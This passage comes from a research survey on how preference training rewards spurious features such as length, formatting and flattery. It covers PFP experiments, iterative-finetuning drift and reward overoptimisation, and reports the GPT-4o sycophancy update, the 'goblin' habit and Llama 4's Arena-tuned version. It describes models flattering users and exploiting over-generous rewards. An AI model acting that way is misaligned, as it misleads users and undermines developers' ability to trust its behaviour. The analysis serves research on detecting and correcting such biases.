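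The PFP experiments started with a Mistral-7B model that had been fine-tuned on example conversations, and trained it with DPO on 10,000 seed pairs from UltraFeedback. Four rounds followed, each with 5,000 new prompts. SPA and Iterative DPO were run on the same prompts for comparison. SPA is the closest comparison because PFP uses its labelling method. The Iterative DPO runs also used a much weaker penalty ($\beta=0.01$ instead of 0.1), which makes any difference from PFP harder to interpret.

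For every new prompt, PFP's classifiers first estimate the probability of each sub-feature in each of the five domains. Since these predictions are only moderately accurate and favour the common sub-features, PFP then adjusts them. Let $q_\phi(x)$ be the classifier's probabilities for prompt $x$, $q(x)$ the adjusted ones, $X$ the set of new prompts and $P$ the distribution in the seed data. The aim is

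$$\min_q\ \mathrm{CE}(q_\phi,q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j q(x)_j=1,\qquad \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}q(x)=P$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which here keeps the adjusted probabilities close to the classifier's. The first constraint makes each prompt's probabilities add up to one, and the second makes their average over all prompts equal the seed distribution.

The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm finds such an adjustment by correcting for one constraint at a time. Suppose there are two prompts and two options, depth and practicality, and the seed data have 60% depth. The classifier gives depth a probability of 90% for a prompt asking how mortgages work and 70% for one asking how to remove a coffee stain. The average is 80%, which is higher than the 60% in the seed data.

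With two prompts, the probabilities for depth should add up to 1.2, but they add up to 1.6. The algorithm multiplies them by 0.75, giving 0.675 and 0.525. The probabilities for practicality, 0.1 and 0.3, should add up to 0.8, so it doubles them to 0.2 and 0.6. The averages are now right, but the mortgage prompt's two numbers add up to 0.875 and the stain prompt's to 1.125. Dividing each prompt's numbers by their sum fixes this, at the cost of a small error in the averages, and the algorithm repeats both corrections until the error disappears:

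| Probability of depth | Mortgage prompt | Stain prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's prediction | 90.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| After one pass | 77.1% | 46.7% | 61.9% |
| After two passes | 75.7% | 44.7% | 60.2% |
| Final value | 75.5% | 44.5% | 60.0% |

The mortgage prompt is still more likely to receive depth than the stain prompt, so the method keeps the classifier's ranking. However, it assumes that new prompts need the same mix of features as the old ones. If the new set contained more questions that need depth, the algorithm would still assign another feature to some of them.

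PFP then draws one sub-feature per domain for each prompt and has GPT-4o turn the five into a system prompt, a short paragraph on how the policy should answer. For example, the system prompt for the sub-features format, formal, accuracy, basic and depth describes a formal and precise expert whose user has little background knowledge. GPT-4o writes two versions of the system prompt for each prompt, and the policy answers once under each, because two answers under the same version were often too similar for a useful comparison. PFP then picks one of the two system prompts at random, labels the answers by SPA's rule given that system prompt, and trains the policy on the result.

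Kim and colleagues also make the two versions more alike over the rounds by lowering GPT-4o's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1.25 in the first round to 0.5 in the fourth. They expect this to make the comparisons gradually harder and the training more effective.

### Results after four rounds

The main results come from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares each answer with a GPT-4 answer, and MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores answers from 0 to 10:

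| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.58% | 901 | 6.34 |
| DPO on the seed pairs | 9.93% | 1,409 | 6.34 |
| DPO on the seed pairs, with system prompts | 9.27% | 1,135 | 6.61 |
| Iterative DPO | 13.13% | 1,709 | 6.53 |
| SPA | 14.23% | 2,412 | 6.56 |
| PFP | 15.24% | 1,187 | 6.88 |

The PFP model has the highest win rate, and its answers are about half as long as the SPA model's. When asked what soil suits a cactus, the Iterative DPO model writes an introduction, five numbered points and a summary, while the PFP model gives much the same advice in one paragraph.

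The difference in win rate is less certain than the difference in length. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more random seeds, and the average win rate was 14.61% for PFP and 13.15% for SPA. They cite the low variance as evidence that the difference is statistically significant, but a t-test on the six values gives a p-value of about 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison also relies on the length adjustment, which can favour short answers more than readers do.

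With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, PFP reached a win rate of 15.05%, compared with 10.12% for DPO on the seed pairs. The answers grew only from 1,046 to 1,082 characters. This suggests the method works on more than one model. The Llama experiment did not include SPA or Iterative DPO, so it does not show an advantage over other online methods.

### Why the answers stay short

PFP's final answers were shorter than those of the other methods partly because they were shorter before the first round. Its starting model, trained on the seed pairs with system prompts, wrote 1,135 characters on average, whereas the model trained without system prompts wrote 1,409. This difference of 274 characters is about half of the final gap between PFP and Iterative DPO, and 22% of the gap between PFP and SPA. Answers then grew by 5% under PFP, 21% under Iterative DPO and 71% under SPA, so PFP also limited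 growth during the rounds.

Preserving the seed distribution seems to contribute little to the reduction in length. When Kim and colleagues assigned features at random, regardless of the prompt, the answers still averaged only 1,211 characters, so preserving the distribution can explain at most about 24 characters of the reduction. The rest probably comes from the system prompts. They may give the policy something to follow other than the tendency to write more, or a fixed mix of instructions may hold length steady whatever the mix is.

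Kim and colleagues also compared PFP with two direct corrections for length, both applied to Iterative DPO. One subtracts a cost for length from the reward model's score, and the other is the length-regularised DPO of Park and colleagues:

| Method | Average length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 1,709 | 13.13% | 6.53 |
| With a length penalty on the reward | 1,689 | 12.19% | 6.60 |
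| With length-regularised DPO | 1,613 | 13.07% | 6.80 |
| PFP | 1,187 | 15.24% | 6.88 |

They conclude that heuristic length control is often unstable, but their comparison is a weak test of this. They chose the strength of each correction after a single round, trying three values for the penalty and two for the regularised loss. In that round, uncorrected Iterative DPO lengthened answers by only 9 characters, from 1,409 to 1,418, so there was almost nothing to correct. The published formula for the regularised loss also places the length term outside the logistic function, where it would have no effect on training. This is probably a misprint, but if the code had the same error, the regularised run was ordinary Iterative DPO.

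Length corrections have worked much better over several rounds elsewhere. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, a length penalty prevented a significant increase in length over the same three rounds. A better-tuned penalty might have brought Iterative DPO's answers much closer to PFP's.

### What the win rate depends on

Kim and colleagues tested several versions of PFP with one part missing or changed:

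| Version of PFP | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 15.24% | 1,187 |
| Random features | 11.58% | 1,211 |
| Classifier's features without the adjustment | 12.52% | 1,226 |
| One system prompt for both answers | 10.79% | 1,276 |
| Two system prompts at a constant temperature | 12.30% | 1,217 |
| 10,000 adjustment steps instead of 100 | 12.25% | – |
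| Temperature rising over the rounds instead of falling | 11.64% | – |

Every changed version of PFP scores below SPA (14.23%) and Iterative DPO (13.13%). The drops are larger than the variation between PFP's random seeds, so the adjustment seems to help. The way PFP produces its two answers also seems to help. With the adjustment but only one system prompt, the win rate was 10.79%, 1.5 points above the starting model's.

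The result for the version with 10,000 steps fits the idea behind PFP least well. The extra steps push the assigned features harder towards the seed distribution, but the win rate falls by 3 points, so preserving the distribution more strictly did not make the model better. Kim and colleagues say that the extra steps lose information about individual prompts, which is plausible.

Because the results are so sensitive to the settings, the 15.24% looks like the result of a favourable combination. If the researchers chose those settings by their scores on AlpacaEval, the figure is probably somewhat too high. A separate two-round experiment used the same settings with prompts from another dataset, OpenHermesPreferences. PFP's win rate was 12.51%, compared with 12.17% for SPA, but its MT-Bench score was slightly lower (6.68 compared with 6.78).

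### Feature drift, harmlessness and honesty

Kim and colleagues measured drift as the KL divergence between the feature distributions of the initial model's and the later model's answers to the AlpacaEval prompts. The divergence grew over the rounds for SPA and Iterative DPO but changed little for PFP in any of the five domains. Using two system prompts and lowering the temperature also helped keep PFP's divergence small, so the adjustment was not the only cause.

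The comparison measures drift from the initial model, which was trained with DPO on the seed pairs, so it leaves out any skew that model already had. A policy that corrected this skew by returning to the seed distribution would count as having drifted, and a policy that learned nothing would get a perfect score.

Training on the seed pairs had already moved the features away from those of the model before preference training, though less when the training included system prompts. So, as with length, some of PFP's benefit may come from this first training step rather than the four rounds.

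PFP's most consistent advantage is on Anthropic-HHH, a set of paired answers with human labels for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Over the rounds, PFP's accuracy rose from 47% to 73% for harmlessness and from 63% to 81% for honesty, while SPA and Iterative DPO declined clearly on both. PFP averaged 73.67% over the benchmark and SPA 43.67%. The two versions of PFP with changed settings still scored 68.69% and 62.22%. On the second dataset, the gap between PFP and SPA was larger, at 75.97% against 34.58%.

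These figures measure how the policy scores existing answers, not how often it writes something harmful or false itself. Kim and colleagues checked whether the score implied by DPO was higher for the answer that people preferred. SPA's average is below the 50% expected from guessing, so its implied scores must rise with some feature that is more common in the answers people did not prefer. Length is a plausible candidate, since refusals and admissions of ignorance are usually short.

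PFP's gains may also come from its system prompts. Each prompt includes a sub-feature from the harmlessness domain, such as safety or accuracy, and GPT-4o is instructed to prioritise harmlessness as that sub-feature specifies when writing the prompt. The policy was therefore trained with such prompts in every round, whatever the mix of features. The version with random features would test this explanation well, but Kim and colleagues report only its AlpacaEval and MT-Bench results.

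### Continuing from the last model or starting again

In SPA, Iterative DPO and PFP, each round continues training the policy from the previous round. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They used DPO on 100 examples to give a small Qwen3 model a trait, such as superstitious optimism about luck. In each later cycle, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait.

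The luck score rose or held steady in most settings when each cycle continued from the latest model, and in some runs it climbed to an extreme. The traits mostly did not grow when each cycle restarted from the original model. Because the answers in both cases came from the same kind of comparison, the difference is good evidence that drift can build up in the model itself as well as in the data.

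Supervised training on the model's own answers, without rejected answers, seldom strengthened a trait either. Of 270 runs in which models learned from documents written by their predecessors, only 12 met the researchers' criterion for amplification, a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale by the fourth cycle or later. Each cycle also restarted from the original model, so these runs do not show that supervised training would be safe if it continued from the latest model.

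The formula for DPO suggests that starting again limits drift but does not rule it out. Let $p$ be the latest model and $q$ the original one. If the chosen answers come from $p$ and the rejected ones from $q$, the loss is lowest when the score of an answer is $\log\big(p(y)/q(y)\big)$ plus a constant. Training to the exact optimum then gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

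Suppose the original model uses headings in 50% of its answers and the first trained model in 60%, with no other difference. At $\beta=1$, restarting from the original model in each later cycle keeps the rate at 60%. Training from the latest model and using it as the reference raises the rate to 69% in the next cycle and 84% in the one after. But at $\beta=0.5$, restarting from the original model also raises it to 69% and then 84%.

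Roe and colleagues used values of $\beta$ as low as 0.1 and still saw little growth after restarts, probably because their short training runs stopped well before the optimum. The one exception fits this explanation. A trait did grow after restarts when they used a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each cycle, both of which mean more training, although it stopped growing after the second cycle. A developer who trains for longer might therefore get less protection from restarts than these experiments suggest.

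Continued training did more than lengthen the answers. In one run for a mystical, effusive trait, it turned them into strings of very short sentences. The models otherwise remained fairly coherent, and Roe and colleagues consider this the most worrying case because a model can become more biased and still appear to work normally.

In every cycle, the researchers counted the newer model's answer as preferred without using a judge. This was a simplified stand-in for users who keep favouring a model's latest habits. The experiment shows what happens if such a preference persists, but not whether real users have it or would keep it once the trait became extreme. The researchers also used only twelve questions per trait.

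### Fresh labels in every round

Repeated rounds can also make a reward signal more accurate. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds, each time collecting new labels on the latest policy's answers and training a new reward model. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels in place of human judges. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on the labels had 70 million in most runs.

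The experiments measured overoptimisation, which occurs when a policy's score from the trained reward model keeps rising while its score from the simulated judge does not. The gap narrowed over the rounds, mostly in the first three. The best results came from pooling the labels from all rounds and restarting each round from the model before RLHF. When training continued from the previous round's policy instead, the policy could not recover from early overoptimisation, and its average score from the simulated judge did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

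New labels help here because they cover the answers that the policy has started to write. If a reward model wrongly gives high scores to rambling answers, the policy will write more of them, the judge will mark them down, and the next reward model can learn from the correction. Kim and colleagues ran iterative DPO without this step, since their reward model never changed, and SPA's labels come from the drifting policy.

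However, a new reward model can correct only the errors that the judge would recognise. If the judge also likes rambling answers, each round of labels teaches the reward model that preference more accurately. Wolf and colleagues could not have detected this, because they used the simulated judge to decide which answers were good. Their results support fresh labels and restarts as a remedy for a faulty reward model, but a skew in the judges' own preferences could persist through every round.

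## Observations of deployed chat models

The training experiments used small models and mostly public datasets. Companies train their chat models on private data with many reward signals, so outsiders usually see only the finished model's answers. In a few cases the developer has explained how a habit arose. Outsiders can't check these explanations, but they are the best available evidence on over-rewarded features in models that millions of people use.

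### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

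OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training in unusual detail. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals rate each answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the user ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

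An invented example shows how changing only the weights on two signals can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a candid one, while user ratings score it 0.3 higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.10 lower than the candid one's. With equal weights, it is 0.05 higher. Starting from an even split at $\beta=0.1$, the formula for a single feature gives flattery in 27% of answers with the 80/20 weights and 62% with equal weights.

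A user who gives a thumbs-up rates one answer without necessarily seeing another, so the rating is different from a preference pair. Someone who likes a flattering reply may never learn what a candid one would have offered. The rater is also the person who wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy in that situation. The GPT-4o case fits their conjecture but can't confirm it, because several things changed at once.

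User preference data, in this broader sense, is therefore a documented contributor to sycophancy, but how much it contributed is unknown. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and does not report a training run without the new signal. OpenAI has also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect.

Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them, so the A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight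 to the users' response.

The update was an improvement when judged by users' immediate reactions, but it was skewed when judged by the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. In its first statement on the affair, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI added a third standard. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

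### The goblins

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The models were putting these creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to the reward for an optional personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for playful language.

When mentions of goblins became even more common with GPT-5.4, OpenAI checked where they occurred. Responses with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, a response with Nerdy therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as a response without it.

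The system prompt could explain part of that. To see whether training also contributed, OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks from its reinforcement learning runs, some with a goblin or gremlin and some without. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the creature answers in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. These were not counterfactual pairs, so the creature answers may also have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was meant to encourage. Either way, the policy could learn to use the creature words. The 76.2% figure also doesn't measure how strongly the reward favoured those answers.

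The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the prompt as in those written with it. The habit also spread through reused text. Developers often use answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised training, and OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

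OpenAI doesn't say how much each route contributed. Roe and colleagues rarely saw supervised training on a model's own answers strengthen a trait, but in the goblin case a reward had already been reinforcing the habit before the model's answers were used as training examples.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex, its coding tool.

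The documented cause here is an over-generous reward, but it is unknown whether preference data produced that reward. The reward for the Nerdy personality could have come from a reward model trained on preference pairs or from a language model that scored answers against a description of the personality. OpenAI does not specify which, and it mentions preference data only as one of the places where answers with the habit can be reused.

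The goblin mentions were also unusually easy to investigate, because anyone with access to the logs can count a rare word. A tendency to write a paragraph too many or concede a point too quickly could spread from one setting to another in the same way, and be much harder to trace because there is no such word to count.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Around the same time, a different version competed on Chatbot Arena under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Users noticed that the two versions differed in writing style, and LMArena, which runs the site, published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons.

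Findeis and colleagues had the public model answer the same prompts and compared its answers with the Arena version's, trait by trait. A positive strength means that the Arena version showed more of a trait. It scored 0.97 for verbosity, 0.96 for bold and italic text and 0.95 for an enthusiastic tone. It also complimented the user's question more (0.92) and used more casual language (0.83), but it followed the requested output format less strictly (−0.14). A strength of 0.97 means that the Arena version was more verbose in at least 97% of pairs, but it does not measure how much longer the answers were.

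LMArena described the Arena version of Llama 4 as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta labelled it "optimized for conversationality" and that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) interprets the model's long, formatted answers and frequent emoticons as a sign that Meta had tuned it for the benchmark.

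Arena votes would explain the length and formatting well, since voters favour both, but they explain the rest less well. In the 2024 Arena data, voters' preferences had a strength of only 0.03 for an enthusiastic tone and 0.02 for compliments, and voters slightly favoured answers that followed the requested format. Training may have amplified very weak preferences, or the enthusiasm may have come with some other feature that voters liked. Meta could also have used different preference data or trained the model to sound chatty. Preference data is a plausible cause of the Arena version's style, and LMArena's description supports this explanation, but the data and the training method are not public.

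The public version scored much worse on LMArena. AI News reports that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This would be expected if the style had been winning votes, but the two versions may also have differed in the quality of their content. Telling the two explanations apart would require rewritten answers.

### Claude, GPT and Gemini over about a year

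Findeis and colleagues also tracked three model families across releases. They gave ten models the same 500 English prompts from Chatbot Arena and compared each answer with one from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the sycophantic update. In the table, positive values mean that a model showed more of the trait than GPT-4o, and each cell lists values from the oldest model to the newest.

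| Trait | Claude (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.7) | GPT (5, 5.1 and 5.3 Chat) | Gemini (2.5, 3 and 3.1 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold and italic text | −0.42, 0.11, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.69, −0.50, −0.43 | 0.71, 0.65, 0.68 |
| Structured formatting | −0.21, 0.05, 0.19, 0.30 | 0.42, −0.63, −0.47 | 0.70, 0.53, 0.50 |
| Verbosity | −0.26, 0.09, −0.04, 0.09 | 0.23, −0.85, −0.58 | 0.74, 0.38, 0.59 |
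| Compliments on the user's question | −0.07, −0.02, −0.05, −0.01 | 0.20, −0.10, 0.00 | 0.55, −0.03, 0.03 |
| Follow-up question at the end | −0.03, 0.06, 0.06, 0.23 | 0.46, 0.07, 0.16 | −0.14, −0.15, −0.10 |
| Ethical considerations | −0.04, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01 | −0.02, −0.06, −0.04 | 0.11, 0.06, 0.09 |

The newest model in each family praises the user's question about as often as GPT-4o did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier model, praised it much more often. A value near zero means that praise is back at its late-2024 level, not that it has disappeared. The tendency to raise ethical considerations hardly changed in any family.

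Findeis and colleagues report notable differences within and between model families, but the gap between the highest and lowest family in bold and italic text is about as wide at the end of the period as at the start. Claude models went from using less bold than GPT-4o to using more, GPT models went the other way, and Gemini stayed high throughout. The families moved somewhat further apart in verbosity.

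Of the three model families, GPT changed the most. For each trait, Findeis and colleagues took the largest difference between any two models in a family, then averaged these differences over all 40 traits. The average was 0.26 for GPT and 0.13 for each of the other two families, even though the GPT models were released closer together in time.

The switch from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 suggests that a model's style is an unreliable guide to its developer's preference data. GPT-5's answers were longer and more formatted than GPT-4o's, but within a few months GPT-5.1's were much shorter and plainer. Users' preferences are unlikely to have changed that quickly. It seems more likely that OpenAI changed the style deliberately, perhaps with new reward weights or a length correction. The role of preference data in the trends in all three families is unknown.

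These measurements also depend on the annotator. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the responses, including those from other Gemini models, so the researchers repeated the labelling with Claude Haiku 4.5. The ten models' order on a given trait mostly held, with a median rank correlation of 0.83, compared with at most about 0.93 for repeated sampling with a single annotator. For bold text and compliments, no Gemini model's value changed by more than 0.11.

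Politeness scores varied much more between annotators. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.47 with the Gemini annotator and −0.22 with the Claude annotator. Both annotators rated Gemini 3 Pro less polite than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only the Gemini annotator rated Gemini 2.5 Pro more polite than GPT-4o. GPT-5.1's score for casual language was much higher with the Claude annotator. The higher score fits better with OpenAI's report that users complained about an oddly overfamiliar tone after the model's launch.

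A model's style can also change without any new training, as happened when OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt in April. Findeis and colleagues used models through OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models, and people who use the companies' own apps may get different defaults. Some developers deliberately train a model's character. The warmth or brevity of a finished model could come from any of these sources, and nobody can tell which from its answers alone.

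### OpenAI's current position on length and flattery

OpenAI now presents flattery as a fault that it measures and corrects. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI claims that GPT-5 was more than two-thirds less sycophantic than its predecessor. The same article cites research by Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, which found the later GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (March 2026) presented OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, which covers personality and style as well as safety and honesty.

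On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to make its answers more concise and less excessively flattering, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. The change applies to people on the Free and Go plans or without an account, but not to the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers, so answer length can depend on the user's plan. Shorter answers also cost less to generate, so a change in length may not result from anyone's preferences.

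Users may not welcome less flattery. Tom's Guide cites a Stanford study from March 2026 in which 11 models sided with people who described personal dilemmas 49% more often than humans did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced they were right. In the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, however, people chose the sycophantic answer only about half the time. Those judges were reading replies to opinions that weren't their own, which may explain the difference.

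When OpenAI announced an earlier Model Spec, it described a default style that was warm, empathetic and helpful, with guidance on formatting such as when to use bullet points. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI dropped most of the detailed style rules from the October 2026 version and now asks the model to adapt its tone to each person's preferences. This makes the document less useful as an intended distribution for style. An auditor who finds headings in 80% of answers can no longer compare that share with a general rule, and would need to know what each user wanted. Flattery is a harder case because some users want it, but honesty remains one of the five values around which OpenAI organised the new version.

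## Trials of corrections, and whether the bias moves elsewhere

When a model pads its answers or flatters its users, developers can correct the preference data, the reward model or the training objective. Length-regularised DPO and preference matching change the objective, while PFP sets the features of the answers that enter each round. The corrections below change the data or the reward model. Researchers often test these corrections by having the reward model score a fixed set of answers, but the policy trained on the corrected scores may write quite different answers.

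### New pairs and new labels

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the biases found in their rewriting experiment with counterfactual data augmentation. They paired answers with versions rewritten to have more of a feature, such as jargon, and labelled the rewritten versions as rejected. They then fine-tuned the reward models on data that included these pairs.

Averaged over the features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between the models' skew rate and people's fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. The models' overall scores on RewardBench stayed about the same.

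The second improvement is much larger than the first and may explain a good part of it. A model can match people's overall rate without predicting which answers they prefer. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 33.7% of pairs and the model's choices are unrelated to theirs. Each point by which the model lowers its rate of choosing the longer answer then reduces disagreement by about 0.33 points. For jargon, which people chose in 20.9% of pairs, the reduction is 0.58 points. Lowering the rate by 10.5 points would therefore reduce disagreement by 3 to 6 points, even if the model had learned nothing about which answers people prefer.

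The added pairs also always reject the answer with more of the feature. That is reasonable for vagueness, since hardly anyone wants vague answers about research. But people preferred structured answers about as often as the reward models did, so always penalizing structure could create a bias against it.

Movva and colleagues tested relabelling on data from Chatbot Arena. They used the features they had found in the data to identify pairs in which a harmful answer had won, changed the labels and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety cases in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to about 46%, so the new model still got more than half of them wrong. General performance did not fall.

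This correction replaces the voters' preferences with the developer's specification. That would be harder to do for length, since specifications seldom set a target for it. Relabelling in favour of refusals could also teach the reward model to favour refusing harmless requests.

### Fitting and subtracting the effect of length

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, correct the reward model rather than the labels. They train an ordinary reward model, fit a small second model to how the first model's scores vary with length, and use the fitted relation to remove the length effect. The relation can be a curve, so an extra 50 words can count for more in a short answer than in a long one. They report that policies trained with the corrected reward model were less verbose and had higher length-controlled win rates.

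A curve fitted to scores by length may reflect differences between prompts as well as the reward model's bias toward length. Suppose a simple question has answers of 100 and 120 words that both score 1, and a harder question has answers of 300 and 320 words that both score 3. Over all four answers, the score rises by about 0.01 per word, although length doesn't affect the score within either question. Subtracting this trend creates an advantage of about 0.2 points for the shorter answer to each question.

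*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the earlier correction from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) on five reward models, each of which scored 64 answers to every prompt. The average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled, but rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, among answers to the same prompt. After the correction, four of the five models favoured shorter answers to the same prompt, and three of those four had previously favoured longer ones. Best-of-N selection and any training that compares answers to one prompt depend on the correlation within a prompt.

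### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues propose to remove length from the reward model's internal representation instead. Just before a reward model computes its score, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers average this list over verbose correct answers to mathematics questions, and again over concise correct answers to the same questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$. They then subtract the part of $h$ that lies along $p$:

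$$h_{\text{null}}=h-(p^\top h)\,p$$

Suppose the list has only two numbers and $p=(0.6,\,0.8)$. One answer has $h=(2,\,1)$. A second answer has one more unit of verbosity and is otherwise the same, so its $h$ is $(2.6,\,1.8)$. If the score is the first number plus half the second, the answers score 2.5 and 3.5. After the subtraction, both answers have $h=(0.8,\,-0.6)$ and score 0.5. The method needs no retraining, but it also removes anything else that the reward model represents along the same direction.

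The researchers tested the correction on mathematics questions, each with three answers: a correct one averaging about 171 words, an incorrect one averaging about 184, and a verbose rewrite of the correct one averaging about 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
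|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

A model without a length bias should do equally well on both versions of the correct answer. DeBERTa did far better on the verbose version, but only because it preferred long answers. Once the correction removed that preference, it was close to guessing on both. The four newer models had the opposite bias and often preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers had trained them on data curated to avoid rewarding length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this went too far. The correction narrowed the gap between the two versions for all four models, though the change for Skywork-Llama-8B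 was not statistically significant.

Only the verbose answers had been rewritten, not the concise ones. The work on double rewriting showed that a rewrite can change more than the intended feature, so the direction $p$ may partly represent the rewriter's habits, which makes tests on other data important. On RewardBench 2, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers count this as no worse than before because they had allowed a loss of up to 5 points. That allowance is generous, since about 5 points also separate the five best models on the leaderboard.

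In the test with 64 answers per prompt, the researchers rebuilt the direction from the longest and shortest answers to a separate set of prompts. The average size of the correlation among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. They then compared the highest-scoring of the 64 answers under each reward model before and after correction. Judged by length-controlled win rate, correction improved the selected answers for four of the five models. The exception was the AllenAI model, whose corrected version won 46.2% of its comparisons. On mathematics questions, average accuracy across the five models rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa.

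The same method can remove a bias against hedging. Before the correction, adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the right answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. Afterwards, the drop was close to zero for every model. The correction also weakened a preference worth keeping. Skywork-Llama-8B had always preferred a direct right answer to a hedged one on mathematics questions it could answer, but after the correction it did so only 60% of the time.

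The method did not work well on sycophancy. The researchers added a user's suggested answer to each question and tried to remove the direction for agreement. On one set of questions, this reduced how often Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted a wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced how often the model accepted a correct suggestion, on questions it had got wrong on its own, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The reward model seems to represent helpful and harmful agreement in much the same way, so removing one also removes the other.

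### Possible outcomes of a correction

A corrected reward can also lead a policy to change a feature that nobody meant to change. Lamparth and colleagues, several of whom also wrote *One Bias After Another*, call this reward bias substitution. They define it by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained the same way on the corrected reward. They ask whether the true quality of the answers changed, and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if it has no effect on true quality when the other features are held constant.

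| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | At least one other spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

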